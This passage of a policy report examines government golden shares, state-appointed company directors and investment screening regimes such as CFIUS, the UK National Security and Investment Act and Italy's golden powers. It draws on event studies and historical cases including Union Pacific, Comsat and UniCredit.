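Water companies had similar golden shares, nine of which ended on 1 January 1995, but the companies attracted fewer buyers. Lyonnaise des Eaux of France bid for Northumbrian Water two months later, and Scottish Power bought Southern Water in 1996. By the end of 2000, buyers had taken over only four of the ten companies. Analysts at the time pointed out that most water companies were short of cash, faced heavy spending on water quality and had a stricter regulator.

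The government kept no golden shares in a group of smaller companies that supplied water but did not treat sewage, and bidders could buy these companies immediately. Comparing them with the ten large companies also suggests that the 15% limit delayed takeovers that some investors would have wanted in 1990, though the comparison is rough because the two groups differed in size.

### What investors thought the veto was worth

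An event study measures how a company's share price responds to news by subtracting the change in the whole market from the change in the share price. If a share rises by 11% on a day when the market rises by 1%, the abnormal return is about 10%. Oxera calculated abnormal returns for the electricity and water companies relative to the FTSE All-Share index, and added them up from 20 trading days before each event to 20 days after it.

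Electricity shares did not move unusually on the day the golden shares expired, because investors had known the date for more than four years and prices already reflected it. Investors learned something new when somebody tried to buy a company.

| Event | Target's abnormal return that day | Average for other companies in the sector |
|---|---|---|
| Trafalgar House considers a bid for Northern Electric, 14 December 1994 | 10% | 6.6% |
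| Competition authorities clear that bid, 14 February 1995 | 11.6% | 4% |
| Lyonnaise des Eaux announces its interest in Northumbrian Water, 6 March 1995 | 18% | about 3% |

Nobody had bid for the other companies whose share prices rose, so investors were presumably revising their view of how likely a takeover was and how much a buyer would pay. Oxera concluded that golden shares of this kind deprive shareholders of large takeover premiums. It also thought the rises were consistent with investors expecting mergers to make the companies more efficient.

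The first conclusion is stronger than the second. A buyer may pay a premium because it can run a company better, but also because it expects to take on more debt, pay less tax or charge customers more than the regulator realises. The last possibility mattered in 1995, when Littlechild announced on 7 March that he was considering tighter price controls and electricity shares fell by an average of 16% against the market in a day. The fall was more than twice the average rise when Trafalgar House appeared as a bidder, and Trafalgar House's bid lapsed on 10 March.

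Oxera quotes a different view from The Times, that the bid had drawn attention to Northern's excessive profits and that without it customers might have paid higher prices for another five years. If so, a permanent golden share would have cost customers as well as shareholders money, because it would have prevented the bid that alerted the regulator.

Oxera also looked at six companies that the European Commission had pursued over special rights: BAA, Cimpor, KPN, Portugal Telecom, Repsol and Volkswagen. It found no convincing rise in their share prices when courts ruled against the special rights or governments gave them up. BAA's shares rose around two such dates but lost the gain within 20 trading days. Investors may have expected the news, since the cases had lasted for years. The exception was Cimpor, a Portuguese cement maker, whose shares rose significantly in June 2000 on a takeover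 bid that depended on the government giving up its special rights.

### Do companies with golden shares do worse?

A veto could harm a company even if nobody wants to buy it, because managers who don't fear a takeover may become complacent. Oxera therefore compared its six companies with similar ones that had no golden share. Four of the six did worse overall, particularly in output per employee. Portugal Telecom's output per employee averaged €178,500 a year between 1995 and 2002, against €297,800 at the comparison companies.

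BAA and Cimpor did better than their comparison groups. BAA's output per employee was €227,000, compared with €125,200 at the other airport operators, although several of these still had large state shareholders. Oxera accepted that it could not draw a firm conclusion from six companies in different industries and countries. As stronger evidence, it cited Boardman and Laurin's 2000 study of 99 privatised companies, which found that golden shares had a statistically significant negative effect on long-run share price performance.

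In *Reluctant privatization*, Bortolotti and Faccio (2006) found that governments had given up less control than the word "privatised" implies. They studied 141 companies that governments in developed economies had privatised before 1997, and matched each with a private company of similar size, in the same country and industry where possible. In 2000, governments were still the largest shareholder, or held a golden share (broadly defined), in 62.4% of the privatised companies. The published version of the study adds that civil law countries tended to keep large stakes, while common law countries typically used golden shares.

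To measure value, they divided the market price of each company's shares by the value of its equity in the accounts. A higher market-to-book ratio, as this is called, means that investors expect more from the company. They then tested whether the gap in this ratio between each privatised company and its private match depended on the state's votes or special powers, after allowing for differences such as size and debt.

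Special powers had no significant negative effect on companies' value, and companies in which the state had more votes were generally worth more relative to matched private companies. In 1996, companies whose largest shareholder was the state had an average valuation ratio 0.55 below that of their private matches, and for the other companies the gap was 1.50. By 2000 the gaps had shrunk to 0.48 and 0.68, and neither was statistically significant.

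State control may have raised share prices because investors expected the government to rescue the company. Over the period, 14.3% of the companies that stayed under government control received a bailout, compared with 6.5% of the others. Bailouts benefit shareholders at taxpayers' expense, so a high share price does not show that state control made a company more efficient.

The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other. Boardman and Laurin measured how shares performed after privatisation, while Bortolotti and Faccio measured how highly investors valued companies at particular times. If investors understood a golden share from the start, they would have paid less for the company when the government sold it, and later returns would not necessarily have suffered. Poor returns suggest that the golden share turned out worse than investors had expected, or that these companies disappointed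 them for another reason.

### Why the cause is hard to establish

Governments tend to keep golden shares in companies that they consider important, such as electricity grid operators, airports and arms makers. Many of these companies have little competition, a regulator that limits their profits and a government that would not let them fail. Simply comparing them with other companies therefore mixes the effect of the golden share with the effects of these differences.

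The state's ordinary shareholdings raise the same problem. A government may keep its stake in a company because the company is doing well, or because it is doing so badly that nobody will pay a decent price for the stake. Bortolotti and Faccio tried to correct for this with instrumental variables, which use only the differences in state control that should be unrelated to a company's prospects. The link between the state's voting rights and higher company value became stronger. Because the correction applied only to voting rights, we can learn little from it about golden shares.

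Studying the removal of a golden share doesn't fully isolate its effect either. Ridley gave up the golden share in Jaguar when two bidders were already pursuing the company, so the rise in Jaguar's share price reflects their rivalry as well as his decision. The government kept its golden shares in the generators until it thought the market was competitive, and by then the companies faced different conditions.

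The regional electricity companies are better evidence because the government fixed the expiry date in 1990, long before anyone knew which companies would attract buyers. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that the 15% limit held back takeovers. Share prices on the expiry date show little, though, because investors had known the date in advance.

Lang's surprise announcement in 1996 cost National Power's shareholders almost 6% in a day. This is probably the clearest British evidence of what a single veto costs, but the figure is rough. It comes from one company and doesn't allow for movements in the wider market, and Littlechild's warning earlier that week had already made a successful bid less likely.

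## Whom do government-appointed directors serve, and can they be insulated from politics?

A government-appointed director normally owes loyalty to the company rather than to the minister who chose them. The director cannot simply follow the minister's orders and is often barred from telling the minister what the board is discussing. Governments can shield these directors from political pressure by choosing them on merit and limiting ministers' involvement, but the more they do so, the less control the seat gives the public.

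### Where the appointee's loyalty lies

A British case shows what the duty to the company requires of an appointee. In *Scottish Co-operative Wholesale Society v Meyer* (1958), a co-operative society owned most of a textile company and had put three of its own directors on the board. When the society no longer needed the company, it cut off the company's supplies, and the three directors did nothing to stop the harm. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, made the society buy out the other shareholders at a fair price. Lord Denning said the three had been wrong to put the society first. A minister's appointees would face the same criticism if they stood by while a ministry ruined a company with private shareholders. That risk is smaller if the state owns every share.

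A director appointed by the British government can vote against a board's secret plan to close a factory if they honestly think it would harm the company, but not merely because the minister is worried about the next election. The director also cannot warn the minister about the plan unless the company has agreed to share such information.

In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, directors also owe their duties to the company and all its shareholders. But its courts are more relaxed about directors sharing information. If everyone understands that a director represents a particular shareholder, that shareholder can generally see the same information as the director, as the Delaware Court of Chancery explained in *Kalisman v Friedman* (2013). A Delaware charter can also give one director more votes than the others.

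In France, the board must act in the company's interest, and directors must be discreet about information that the chair presents as confidential. But under the 2014 ordinance on state shareholdings, directors proposed by the state represent its interests as a shareholder. French law therefore recognises a second loyalty, to the state as an investor but not as a regulator or customer.

### Union Pacific: five directors and a fraud

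The U.S. government had directors on the board of a private railway as early as the 1860s. The company, the Union Pacific Railroad, was building the eastern part of the first line to the Pacific with free federal land and a loan of government bonds. In July 1864 Congress raised the number of government directors from two to five, alongside fifteen elected by the shareholders. Only the elected directors had to own at least 50 shares.

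The same act weakened the government's position as a lender. It let the company issue its own bonds, up to the value of the government's, and gave the holders of those bonds the right to be repaid before the government if the railway failed.

Union Pacific's government directors had good access on paper. Every committee had to include at least one of them, and they had to inspect the line and report to the secretary of the interior. Some of their reports survive in HathiTrust's *Reports of the government directors of the Union Pacific Railroad Company*.

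They still failed to stop one of the most notorious frauds of the century. Thomas Durant, who ran the company, paid an associate, Herbert Hoxie, to bid for the construction contract. Hoxie submitted the only bid and won. According to PBS, he then signed the contract over to Durant, who transferred it to Crédit Mobilier, a construction company owned by Durant and other railway insiders. The insiders were now on both sides of the contract, so they earned more when the railway overpaid for its track.

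According to Trains, a federal commission reported in 1888 that officers and directors had made a cash profit of $23.3 million from the railway's construction. History.com's article *Crédit Mobilier* puts the figure at more than $44 million. Much of the difference probably comes from how the shares and bonds used to pay the builders were valued. They would have sold for well below their face value, so the lower figure is a better guide to what the insiders gained.

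One government director, the New York congressman James Brooks, profited from the scheme. He obtained Crédit Mobilier shares while he was on Union Pacific's board and put them in his son-in-law's name. A committee of the U.S. House of Representatives investigated share dealings between members of Congress and Oakes Ames, a congressman and leading figure in the railway. It recommended expelling Ames and Brooks, but in 1873 the House only censured them. The public had learned of the scandal from a newspaper, which printed letters from a lawsuit between insiders, and not from the government directors' reports.

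The government directors had five of the twenty votes, so they could not have blocked the contract by themselves. Three federal commissioners had more direct power, because they had to examine each section of track before the company received the government's bonds. But they checked that the track existed and met the required standard, not whether the railway had paid a fair price for it.

Congress later addressed the conflict of interest in *Title 64 Railways*, which barred the railway's directors and officers from having any interest in its contracts beyond their lawful pay. Any of them who paid a prohibited dividend faced up to two years in prison. These rules applied to all the directors, including the fifteen the government had not appointed.

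### Comsat: three seats that helped to pass a law

In 1962 Congress argued over who should own America's communications satellites. Some members wanted public ownership, while others wanted to leave the business to telephone companies such as AT&T. Congress rejected both government ownership and ownership by a single company, and created the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, which Levin (1965), in *Organization and Control of Communications Satellites*, describes as a compromise. U.S. Congress' *Creation of a Communications Satellite Corporation* made Comsat a profit-making company and stated that it was not a government agency.

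Comsat had fifteen directors. Telecoms companies that held its shares elected six, the other shareholders elected six, and the president appointed three with the Senate's consent under U.S. Congress' *Communications Satellite Act of 1962* (1962). Lee Loevinger, then the government's chief antitrust lawyer, later said he had suggested the presidential directors when the bill was stuck in the Senate. In Comsat History's interview *Lee Loevinger*, he said he believed this had done as much as anything to break the deadlock. He was recalling his own idea long afterwards, but it is plausible that a few public seats made a private company easier to accept.

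The first three presidential directors were George Meany, the head of the main trade union federation, Frederic Donner, the chairman of General Motors, and William Hagerty, a university president. None was a government official. They had three votes and no special veto, and the act gave them no separate duty to report to the president.

The government had other ways to supervise Comsat, so it didn't depend on the three directors. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 87-624* (1962) required the president to provide for continuous review of the company's activities. The Federal Communications Commission regulated the company, and NASA launched its satellites. Comsat put its first commercial satellite into orbit in 1965, but there is little reason to credit the directors.

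The directors elected by the telecoms companies had the more obvious conflict of interest, because AT&T could lose business if Comsat offered satellite services within the United States. Comsat's first president, Joseph Charyk, recalled in Comsat History's *Joseph V Charyk Vol 2* that they stayed out of detailed discussions about how to enter that market. A government-appointed director could do the same when the board discusses a government contract or a dispute with a regulator.

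### The Pentagon's approved directors

America uses such directors most widely at defence contractors with foreign owners. The Pentagon wants to buy from these companies without letting their owners see secrets or interfere with classified work, so its Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) requires them to accept directors it has approved. *The Corporate Governance of National Security* (Verstein, 2018) counted about 400 companies with such arrangements, including the American businesses of BAE Systems and Rolls-Royce. Both companies have nationality rules for their boards in Britain and American security rules for their US subsidiaries.

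The two main arrangements for a company under foreign control give the owner very different amounts of power. DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* explains that under a special security agreement, the foreign owner keeps its shareholder rights and has one or two inside directors to represent it on the board. The board also includes three outside directors, all American citizens with security clearances, and one or two cleared executives. According to slides from NDIA, a defence industry association, outside directors must outnumber inside ones. The outside directors and cleared executives form a separate committee that oversees classified work and decides how much notice the owner must give before a visit. The company may need a further government decision before it can work with the most sensitive information.

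A proxy agreement takes nearly all control from the foreign owner. Three cleared Americans with no previous ties to the company or its owner, called proxy holders, vote the owner's shares and sit on the board. They choose the other directors, and the owner has no representative there. They need the owner's consent only to:

- sell the company's assets or a substantial part of them
- pledge or mortgage its shares
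- merge or reorganise it
- dissolve it
- file for bankruptcy

This list closely resembles the reserved matters in a golden share, but here the owner holds the vetoes and government-approved people run the company. Because the owner has so little influence, the company can compete for any classified contract.

In *FOCI Roles and Responsibilities*, DCSA tells outside directors and proxy holders to act in what they believe are the company's best interests, but consistently with America's national security concerns. The company sends the agency a compliance report every year, and the agreement expires after five years. Unlike ordinary government appointees, these directors do not have to guess how much weight to give the public interest, because the agreement specifies when security comes first.

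Verstein found that the programme helps security in some ways, but that its failures are also easy to find. It makes managers less accountable to shareholders, which can raise costs that companies then pass on to the government. He concluded that the programme is often a poor choice because of its cost, though worthwhile in some settings. The government would not release a list of the companies or directors, so he relied largely on interviews and information requests, and outsiders cannot properly measure the programme's results.

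Many of the approved directors are former spies, military officers or law enforcement officials. They know how to handle secrets but may know little about running a business, and they may be too close to the agency that approves them. The Pentagon seems to have recognised that their experience is narrow. Crowell & Moring's *DSS Initiative to Adopt a More Holistic Evaluation of FOCI Boards* (2018) reported a proposal from DCSA's predecessor to judge each nominee by what they would add to the whole board, including experience outside national security.

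| Arrangement | What the directors could see | What they could block | Who received reports | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union Pacific: 5 of 20 directors | Board and committee business, and the line itself | Nothing on their own | The interior secretary | Did not stop the fraud |
| Comsat: 3 of 15 directors | Board business | Nothing on their own | No special reporting line | Helped the law to pass; no clear effect on the company |
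| Special security agreement: 3 outside directors | Board business and classified work | The owner's access to secrets | DCSA, every year | Mixed |
| Proxy agreement: 3 proxy holders | The whole business | Almost any decision | DCSA, every year | Mixed |

### The OECD's rules for state owners

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has the leading international standard on how states should behave as owners. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* (2015), which ministers revised in May 2024, is not binding. It applies to companies that a state owns or controls. A golden share counts only if it gives the state decisive influence, so many of the arrangements in defence and technology companies fall outside it. Its main recommendations on independence are:

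- One body should manage the state's shares, or at least coordinate the ministries that do.
- The state should separate its role as owner from regulation and policy-making.
- Ministers should publish what they want from each company and then leave it to run its own operations.
- The state should choose directors on merit, through a transparent process, and remove them only for good cause.
- Ministers, heads of regulators and other politicians with influence over the company should stay off its board.
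- The board should appoint and dismiss the chief executive.

Civil servants may serve as directors if they are qualified and have no serious conflict of interest, such as a role in regulatory decisions about the same company. David Shapiro, a serving Commerce Department lawyer on US Steel's board, would fit this rule poorly because his department also administers the government's golden share. The ban on influential politicians would probably have kept Brooks off Union Pacific's board, because he could vote in Congress on laws that affected the railway.

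The OECD wants governments to give directions openly, as objectives for the company, rather than through private instructions to directors. It also wants governments to respect the confidentiality of board discussions and to get no more information than their shares entitle them to.

A single ownership body doesn't keep politics out, because it can still report to a single minister. The OECD accepts this arrangement, and France's APE operated under it when it bought the extra Renault shares in 2015.

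### How far states comply

Many governments follow only some of these recommendations. The OECD's *Ownership and Governance of State-Owned Enterprises 2024* found that 53% of jurisdictions had a central ownership model, up from 41% in 2021. But the share with ownership spread across ministries also rose, from 17% to 27%, and only 11% had a central body whose only job was to manage state companies. The table gives some of the main results, which come from slightly different groups of 40 to 49 respondents.

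| Practice | Share of jurisdictions |
|---|---|
| Bans elected politicians from boards | 75% |
| Lets boards set strategy within the government's objectives | 67% |
| Expects boards to appoint and dismiss the chief executive | 60% |
| Has an overall ownership policy | 53% |
| Requires a minimum number of independent directors | 31% |

Of 41 jurisdictions, only Finland and Greece had a definition of an independent director that met the OECD's benchmark and applied to all their state companies. The gap is smaller than this suggests, because another eight used such a definition for some companies, and many of the rest fell short because their definitions did not limit how long a director can serve.

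These figures mostly describe formal rules, which can differ from practice, and governments supplied many of the answers. A country that allows politicians on boards may rarely appoint any, while another may have good laws that it doesn't enforce. In its review of Ukraine, the OECD (2026) praised a new law and ownership policy for state companies but found persistent gaps in carrying them out.

Norway and Sweden come closer than most to arm's-length ownership, in which ministers set goals but leave appointments and operations to professional bodies. Both publish an ownership policy and review it regularly. In its comparison, the OECD gave both countries the top rating for how they set objectives, nominate directors and communicate with boards. Their ratings were lower for safeguards against conflicts of interest and minimum numbers of independent directors, where only some of their companies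 met the standard. Britain, despite having UKGI, had no overall ownership policy.

Even a government that prefers a distant role may intervene in a crisis. Stanford Law School's *The Directors Guild* described how the White House dismissed the chief executive of General Motors in 2009, when the company needed public money to survive. At the insurer AIG, the government kept more distance from the board by appointing trustees, who then nominated six new directors. The article still raised the question of whether Treasury officials knew how to choose directors for banks and other large companies.

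### Do political appointees make companies worse?

The available studies mostly find that companies with political appointees perform worse financially, but they don't firmly establish the cause. Menozzi, Gutiérrez Urtiaga and Vannoni (2012) studied 114 local public utilities in Italy and 1,630 of their directors between 1994 and 2004. Utilities with a higher proportion of directors representing the state or the local council employed more people and had worse financial results.

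The council may have wanted some of those extra jobs. A town that accepts lower profits to keep bus drivers or water engineers in work may be wasting money or making a choice that its voters support, and financial results can't show which.

Fan, Wong and Zhang (2007) studied 790 Chinese companies in which the state had sold some of its shares. Almost 27% had a chief executive who was a current or former government official. Shares in those companies returned almost 18% less than shares in the rest over the three years after listing. Officials may have gone to companies that already had weaker prospects, and a chief executive has far more power than one appointed director.

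To examine why some German banks lost so much in the financial crisis, Hau and Thum (2009) compared 593 supervisory board members at the country's 29 largest banks on 14 measures of education and experience. Board members at state-owned banks had much less experience of finance and management, and banks whose boards knew less about finance tended to lose more. With only 29 banks, this evidence is suggestive, not conclusive, but it supports the OECD's emphasis on merit. It also suggests that a government could improve its boards by choosing better-qualified people, without giving up its right to appoint them.

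### What insulation costs the public

A government-appointed director who was perfectly insulated from politics would take no instructions, keep the board's secrets and stay in office after an election, and so would be hard to distinguish from any other good independent director. The company would benefit from this independence, but a government seeking oversight or influence would gain little from the seat. If the Government Director at BAE could not have told ministers much anyway, Britain lost less than it might seem by giving up the position.

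The OECD recommends that the public exercise control through published objectives and shareholder votes. This is convincing when the state owns most of the company, because the state can then replace a board that ignores its objectives. It also makes ministers publicly responsible for what they ask. A minister who wants a state railway to keep an unprofitable line open has to say so and, under the OECD's guidelines, fund it separately.

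Norway shows how a majority owner can keep this kind of control without running the company. In October 2015 the industry minister, Monica Mæland, said she no longer had confidence in Svein Aaser, the chair of the telecoms company Telenor. She objected that he had not told her everything he knew about a corruption case at VimpelCom, a company in which Telenor had a large stake. Aaser resigned. The state owned about 54% of Telenor's shares, so he could hardly stay without the minister's support, but she had not told the company how to run its networks.

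A government with a tenth of the shares and one board seat could only request that the company follow its published objectives, and it could replace its own appointee but not the chair. Making the appointee less independent would be a mistake, because a director who secretly reports to a minister may break the law and will probably lose the trust of the other directors, who could then discuss sensitive matters elsewhere.

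The Pentagon's approach suits this situation better. It uses a written agreement that sets out what the directors must protect, which matters they control and what the company must report. Other governments could publish similar agreements with only the classified details removed. They could also have the company send the required reports straight to a named official, so that the director would not have to choose between the board's confidence and the minister's.

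## Can investment screening replace a golden share?

Investment screening can replace a golden share if the danger is an unsuitable buyer. A screening law covers whole sectors, including companies that the state never owned, so a government doesn't need a share in each one. But screening does little about what a company's existing owners might do, because officials normally need a deal to review.

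### How CFIUS reviews a deal

CFIUS is a committee of nine US government departments and offices, chaired by the Treasury. It reviews deals that would give a foreign investor control of an American business. It also reviews smaller foreign investments in businesses with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, and some foreign purchases of land near military sites.

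Only some buyers have to file with CFIUS, such as certain investors in critical technology. Many others file anyway, because CFIUS won't normally reopen a deal it has cleared unless the parties misled it or broke an agreement. HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026) points out that CFIUS can review an unreported deal at any time.

A case can go through these stages:

1. The parties send a short declaration, which CFIUS assesses within 30 days, or a full notice.
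2. CFIUS reviews a full notice for up to 45 days.
3. If it needs longer, it investigates for up to 45 more days, with a further 15 in extraordinary circumstances.
4. It clears the deal, with or without conditions, or refers it to the president.
5. The president has 15 days to decide, and can block the deal or order the buyer to sell.

Many cases take longer than this timetable suggests. CFIUS reported that parties withdrew 61 of the 207 notices filed in 2025 and refiled 51 of those 61. Most withdrew because they wanted more time to consider CFIUS's conditions after learning that it saw a security risk.

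CFIUS handled 347 cases in 2025, including 140 declarations. It cleared 15 notices under mitigation agreements, contracts in which the parties accept conditions. The president blocked two deals. The parties abandoned seven others because CFIUS could find no adequate conditions or they refused the ones it proposed. As with golden shares, counting only formal refusals understates the government's influence.

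A mitigation agreement can closely resemble a golden share. It may require the company to keep facilities in the United States, continue supplying the government, consult officials before certain business decisions, or accept a government-approved director or a proxy board. However, the law lets CFIUS impose conditions only for security risks that arise from the deal. CFIUS could make a foreign buyer protect a chemical company's formulas, but it has no general authority to fix dangers that already existed under American owners. The golden share in US Steel stretches this limit because it covers even the company's name. According to Freshfields' *The rise of golden shares*, CFIUS has not publicly imposed another golden share.

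Conditions also need enforcement. At the end of 2025 CFIUS was monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions, but its member agencies made only 40 site visits that year. They had made 79 in 2024, when CFIUS also imposed five civil penalties, according to Wiley Rein's *CFIUS 2024 Annual Report*. The maximum fine for breaking a recent agreement can reach the value of the whole deal.

Courts cannot review a president's decision to block a deal, but they can review how the government reached it. In *Ralls v CFIUS* (2014), a Chinese-owned company challenged an order to sell its wind farm projects near a naval site in Oregon. The appeals court held that the government should have shown the company the unclassified evidence and let it respond.

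### How the British system differs

Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, British buyers face the same rules as foreign ones. Anyone who wants more than 25% of a company that does specified work in a sensitive sector, such as defence or AI, must get approval first. They need approval again to pass 50% or reach 75%. For other deals, notification is voluntary, but a minister can call in a deal for review within six months of learning of it, and usually no later than five years after completion.

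Officials have 30 working days to decide whether to call in a notified deal. A full assessment takes up to 30 more, and the minister can extend it by 45. Requests for information pause the clock, and Paul Weiss' *UK National Security and Investment Act 2025-26 Annual Report Published* estimates that complex cases take about 110 working days from filing.

A minister who finds a risk can issue a final order that imposes conditions on the deal, prohibits it or unwinds it. A deal that needed approval is void if the buyer completes it without permission. The buyer can also be fined up to £10 million or 5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and individuals can go to prison for up to five years.

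A company normally has 28 days to seek judicial review of an order, but judges defer heavily to ministers on national security. In November 2024 the High Court upheld an order requiring LetterOne, an investment firm with Russian shareholders, to sell the broadband company Upp.

In the year to March 2026 the government received 1,324 notifications, up from 1,143. It called in 60 deals, six of which nobody had notified, according to Bristows' *NSIA report no 5*. The number of final orders fell from 17 to nine, only one of which blocked a deal. Dechert's *Insights from the Latest UK National Security and Investment Act Report* (2026) suggests that the government may be becoming more selective.

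### How Italy replaced its golden shares

Italy kept special powers over some of the companies it privatised in the 1990s. In 2009 the European Court of Justice ruled against the criteria for using them. A 2012 decree-law then gave the government "golden powers" over strategic assets, whether or not the state had ever owned the company. The government no longer needed a share or a clause in the company's articles to have such powers.

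The government has since widened the law several times. In 2019 it added contracts for 5G telecoms equipment and services. In 2020, during the pandemic, it extended the law to sectors listed in an EU regulation, including health, food supply, semiconductors and AI. A 2022 decree replaced the temporary pandemic rules with a permanent system.

Companies filed eight notifications under Italy's special powers law in 2014, 83 in 2019, 342 in 2020 and 903 in 2025, according to the prime minister's office's annual report to parliament (Presidenza del Consiglio dei ministri, *Relazione annuale alle Camere in materia di poteri speciali*, 2026). They also made 178 preliminary filings in 2025 to find out whether a deal needed full review. Officials decided that the law didn't apply in 443 of the 903 full cases. Many companies evidently find its limits unclear or prefer to file to be safe.

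The Italian government used its powers in 46 of the 2025 cases. It imposed conditions in 44, 15 of which were annual 5G plans, and vetoed the other two. il Giornale's *Golden Power solo due gli stop* (2026) identifies the vetoed deals as a Singaporean company's purchase of 45% of Exsemicon, a semiconductor firm, and the purchase of 70% of Tekne, which designs military vehicles.

| Country and period | Filings | Allowed with conditions | Blocked |
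|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2025 | 347 | 15 | 2 |
| United Kingdom, year to March 2026 | 1,324 | 8 | 1 |
| Italy, 2025 | 903, plus 178 preliminary filings | 44 | 2 |

The countries count different things, so the table is a poor guide to which system is strictest. Britain receives notifications from domestic buyers, for example, while CFIUS covers only foreign investors.

Italy's law is also closer to a golden share than ordinary screening is, because it covers some decisions that don't involve a buyer. Company resolutions on matters such as mergers, spin-offs and changes to the articles made up about 17% of the 2025 notifications. According to ADVANT Nctm's *Golden Power*, the cabinet used its powers in April 2026 to limit the influence of Sinochem, a Chinese company that was already the largest shareholder in the tyre maker Pirelli.

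### The dispute over UniCredit

The best-known recent use of golden powers was against an Italian bank. UniCredit, which is based in Milan, wanted to buy its smaller rival Banco BPM. In April 2025 the government set conditions for the takeover, which Chambers' *Corporate M and A 2026* (2026) lists. UniCredit had to:

- maintain its ratio of loans to deposits in Italy for five years
- keep up its lending for large projects
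- maintain the Italian investments of Anima, Banco BPM's asset manager
- leave Russia by January 2026

The government said it didn't want Banco BPM's savers to support Russia's economy during the war in Ukraine. But it also hoped to combine the bank with Monte dei Paschi di Siena to create a third large banking group, according to Fortune's *UniCredit withdraws offer to buy rival Banco BPM* (2025).

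In July an administrative court in Rome struck down the conditions on the loan ratio and project lending but upheld those on Russia and Anima, as Fortune's *EU warns Italy over meddling in UniCredit’s Banco BPM takeover* (2025) reported. The ruling on Russia seems about right, because the government could point to a specific security concern. The conditions on the loan ratio and Anima look more like economic policy, although the court upheld the one on Anima. UniCredit withdrew its bid later that month and blamed the government. It has since appealed against the part of the ruling it lost.

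The European Commission opened an infringement procedure against Italy in November 2025. It argued that the golden power law could restrict the free movement of capital and overlapped with the European Central Bank's exclusive powers over banks, according to Eunews. Italy replied in January 2026 and amended the rules for banks and insurers that month. A separate case concerns the conditions on UniCredit. On 1 December 2026 the Commission was still studying Italy's reply and both cases were open, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *UniCredit*. A spokesperson had just said that the Commission would use "every tool available, including enforcement actions" against barriers to mergers, according to The News International's *EU commission promises ‘enforcement actions’ against Italy* (2026).

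Replacing golden shares with a statute has not ended Italy's legal problems in Europe. The Commission wants Italy to base its interventions on clear criteria, much as the Court did in the golden share cases. The dispute has not made the government noticeably more cautious. According to Domani's *Golden power anche tra banche italiane*, Finance Minister Giancarlo Giorgetti has said that golden powers also apply to deals between Italian banks and hinted at conditions on Intesa's offer for Monte dei Paschi.

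### What the new EU rules require

In June 2026 the EU adopted its regulation on compulsory screening, which takes full effect on 17 January 2028. The sectors that every member state must screen include AI, military equipment, critical raw materials and energy, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council approves new framework on screening foreign direct investments* (2026).

The regulation sets minimum standards for screening foreign investors, but national governments will still make the decisions. Jones Day's *Foreign Investment Screening in the EU* (2026) expects differences between countries to persist. The first phase of a review may last up to 45 days, and governments must be able to call in unnotified deals for at least 15 months after completion. Because the regulation covers only foreign investors, it gives governments no new power over a company whose owners are all European.

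### What screening cannot reach

| | Golden share | CFIUS | British act | Italy's golden powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A proposal on a reserved matter | A foreign investment | A purchase of shares, votes or sensitive assets | A purchase, certain company resolutions or a 5G plan |
| Reach over domestic owners | Any reserved matter | None | Only when they buy or sell | When they buy, sell or pass certain resolutions |
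| Continuing control | As long as the share lasts | Only under a mitigation agreement | Only under a final order | Under conditions, and when later resolutions need review |
| Legal review | Company law and, in the EU, the rules on capital movements | Procedure, but not the president's decision to block | Judicial review | Italian courts and EU law |
| Cost to the state | Usually £1, plus a lower price if the state is selling the company | Staff to review deals and monitor conditions | The same | The same |

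The second row matters most for an AI developer. If an American company with only American shareholders decided to release a model that could help people make biological weapons, CFIUS would have nothing to review, because no foreigner would be investing. If the company and its owners were British, a minister could call in a sale of the model, but not the company's own decision to release it. Italy's golden powers might cover a transfer of the technology abroad, but they don't include a general power to approve new products.

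A government could wait until the developer needed foreign money and then ask for safety conditions. But CFIUS would have to connect those conditions to a risk from the new investor, and the developer could avoid the review by raising money at home. The British government may also be notified of fewer AI deals. According to Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026), proposed reforms would narrow compulsory notification for AI while widening it for data centres.

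For takeovers, though, screening is often the better tool. A government can't put a golden share in every start-up that might become strategically important, and it may not know which ones will. But it can pass a law that covers all of them and review a company closely only when somebody wants to buy it.

### Why governments combine the two

In three recent deals, governments that already had screening laws also obtained rights inside the company.

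In December 2024, the Czech investor Daniel Křetínský's EP Group offered the British government a golden share in Royal Mail to help secure its takeover of the company. KWM's *Back to the Future* (2025) explains that the share requires ministers' approval for significant changes to Royal Mail's ownership and for moving its headquarters or tax residence. By contrast, the final order under the 2021 act contained only a general requirement to keep providing services that support national security, according to Freshfields.

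The act probably couldn't have imposed the same limit, because conditions in a final order must address a risk to national security. It would be hard to argue that a postal company creates such a risk by paying its taxes in another country. EP Group could agree to the limit voluntarily, and ministers could then enforce it as shareholders without proving a security risk.

In April 2025 the American investment firm CD&R bought half of Opella, the consumer health business of the French drug maker Sanofi. Opella makes Doliprane, a painkiller found in most French homes. The state development bank, Bpifrance, took 1.8% of the company and a seat on its board. Freshfields calls this a golden share and says it ensured that certain medicines would still be made in France.

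A 1.8% stake and one vote on the board can't keep a factory open, so any guarantee must come from separate promises by Opella and its owners. France could have demanded those promises when it screened CD&R's investment. The board seat adds knowledge of the board's discussions, which could help the state notice a plan to move production before it is too late. However, the director's duty of confidentiality limits what the government may learn. The seat also let ministers tell voters that the state was still involved in the company.

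The Australian government has a single "sovereign share" in Austal Defence Shipbuilding Australia, a subsidiary that Austal created to build naval ships in Western Australia. Austal runs the subsidiary and takes all the profits and losses. The government has information rights and vetoes, and can give directions in limited circumstances. It also has an option to buy the subsidiary if a third party gains control of Austal, buys a substantial part of its business or, with some exceptions, acquires an interest in more than 20% of its shares.

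Hanwha came close to the 20% trigger early on. In March 2025 the South Korean group, which had made several takeover approaches, bought 9.9% of Austal's shares and took out a financial contract that tracked the price of another 9.9%. The government's option counts this kind of indirect interest, so Hanwha's total was 19.8%.

Australia could already use its screening law to refuse a foreign buyer. But its option to buy the naval shipbuilding business applies to a takeover by any third party, including an Australian one, and the government needs working shipyards as well as acceptable owners. If a takeover goes ahead, the government can keep naval shipbuilding from the new owner if it is willing to pay for the business and run it.

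Like older golden shares, these rights may put off bidders. KWM also doubts that a government could force an owner in financial trouble to make the investments it had promised.

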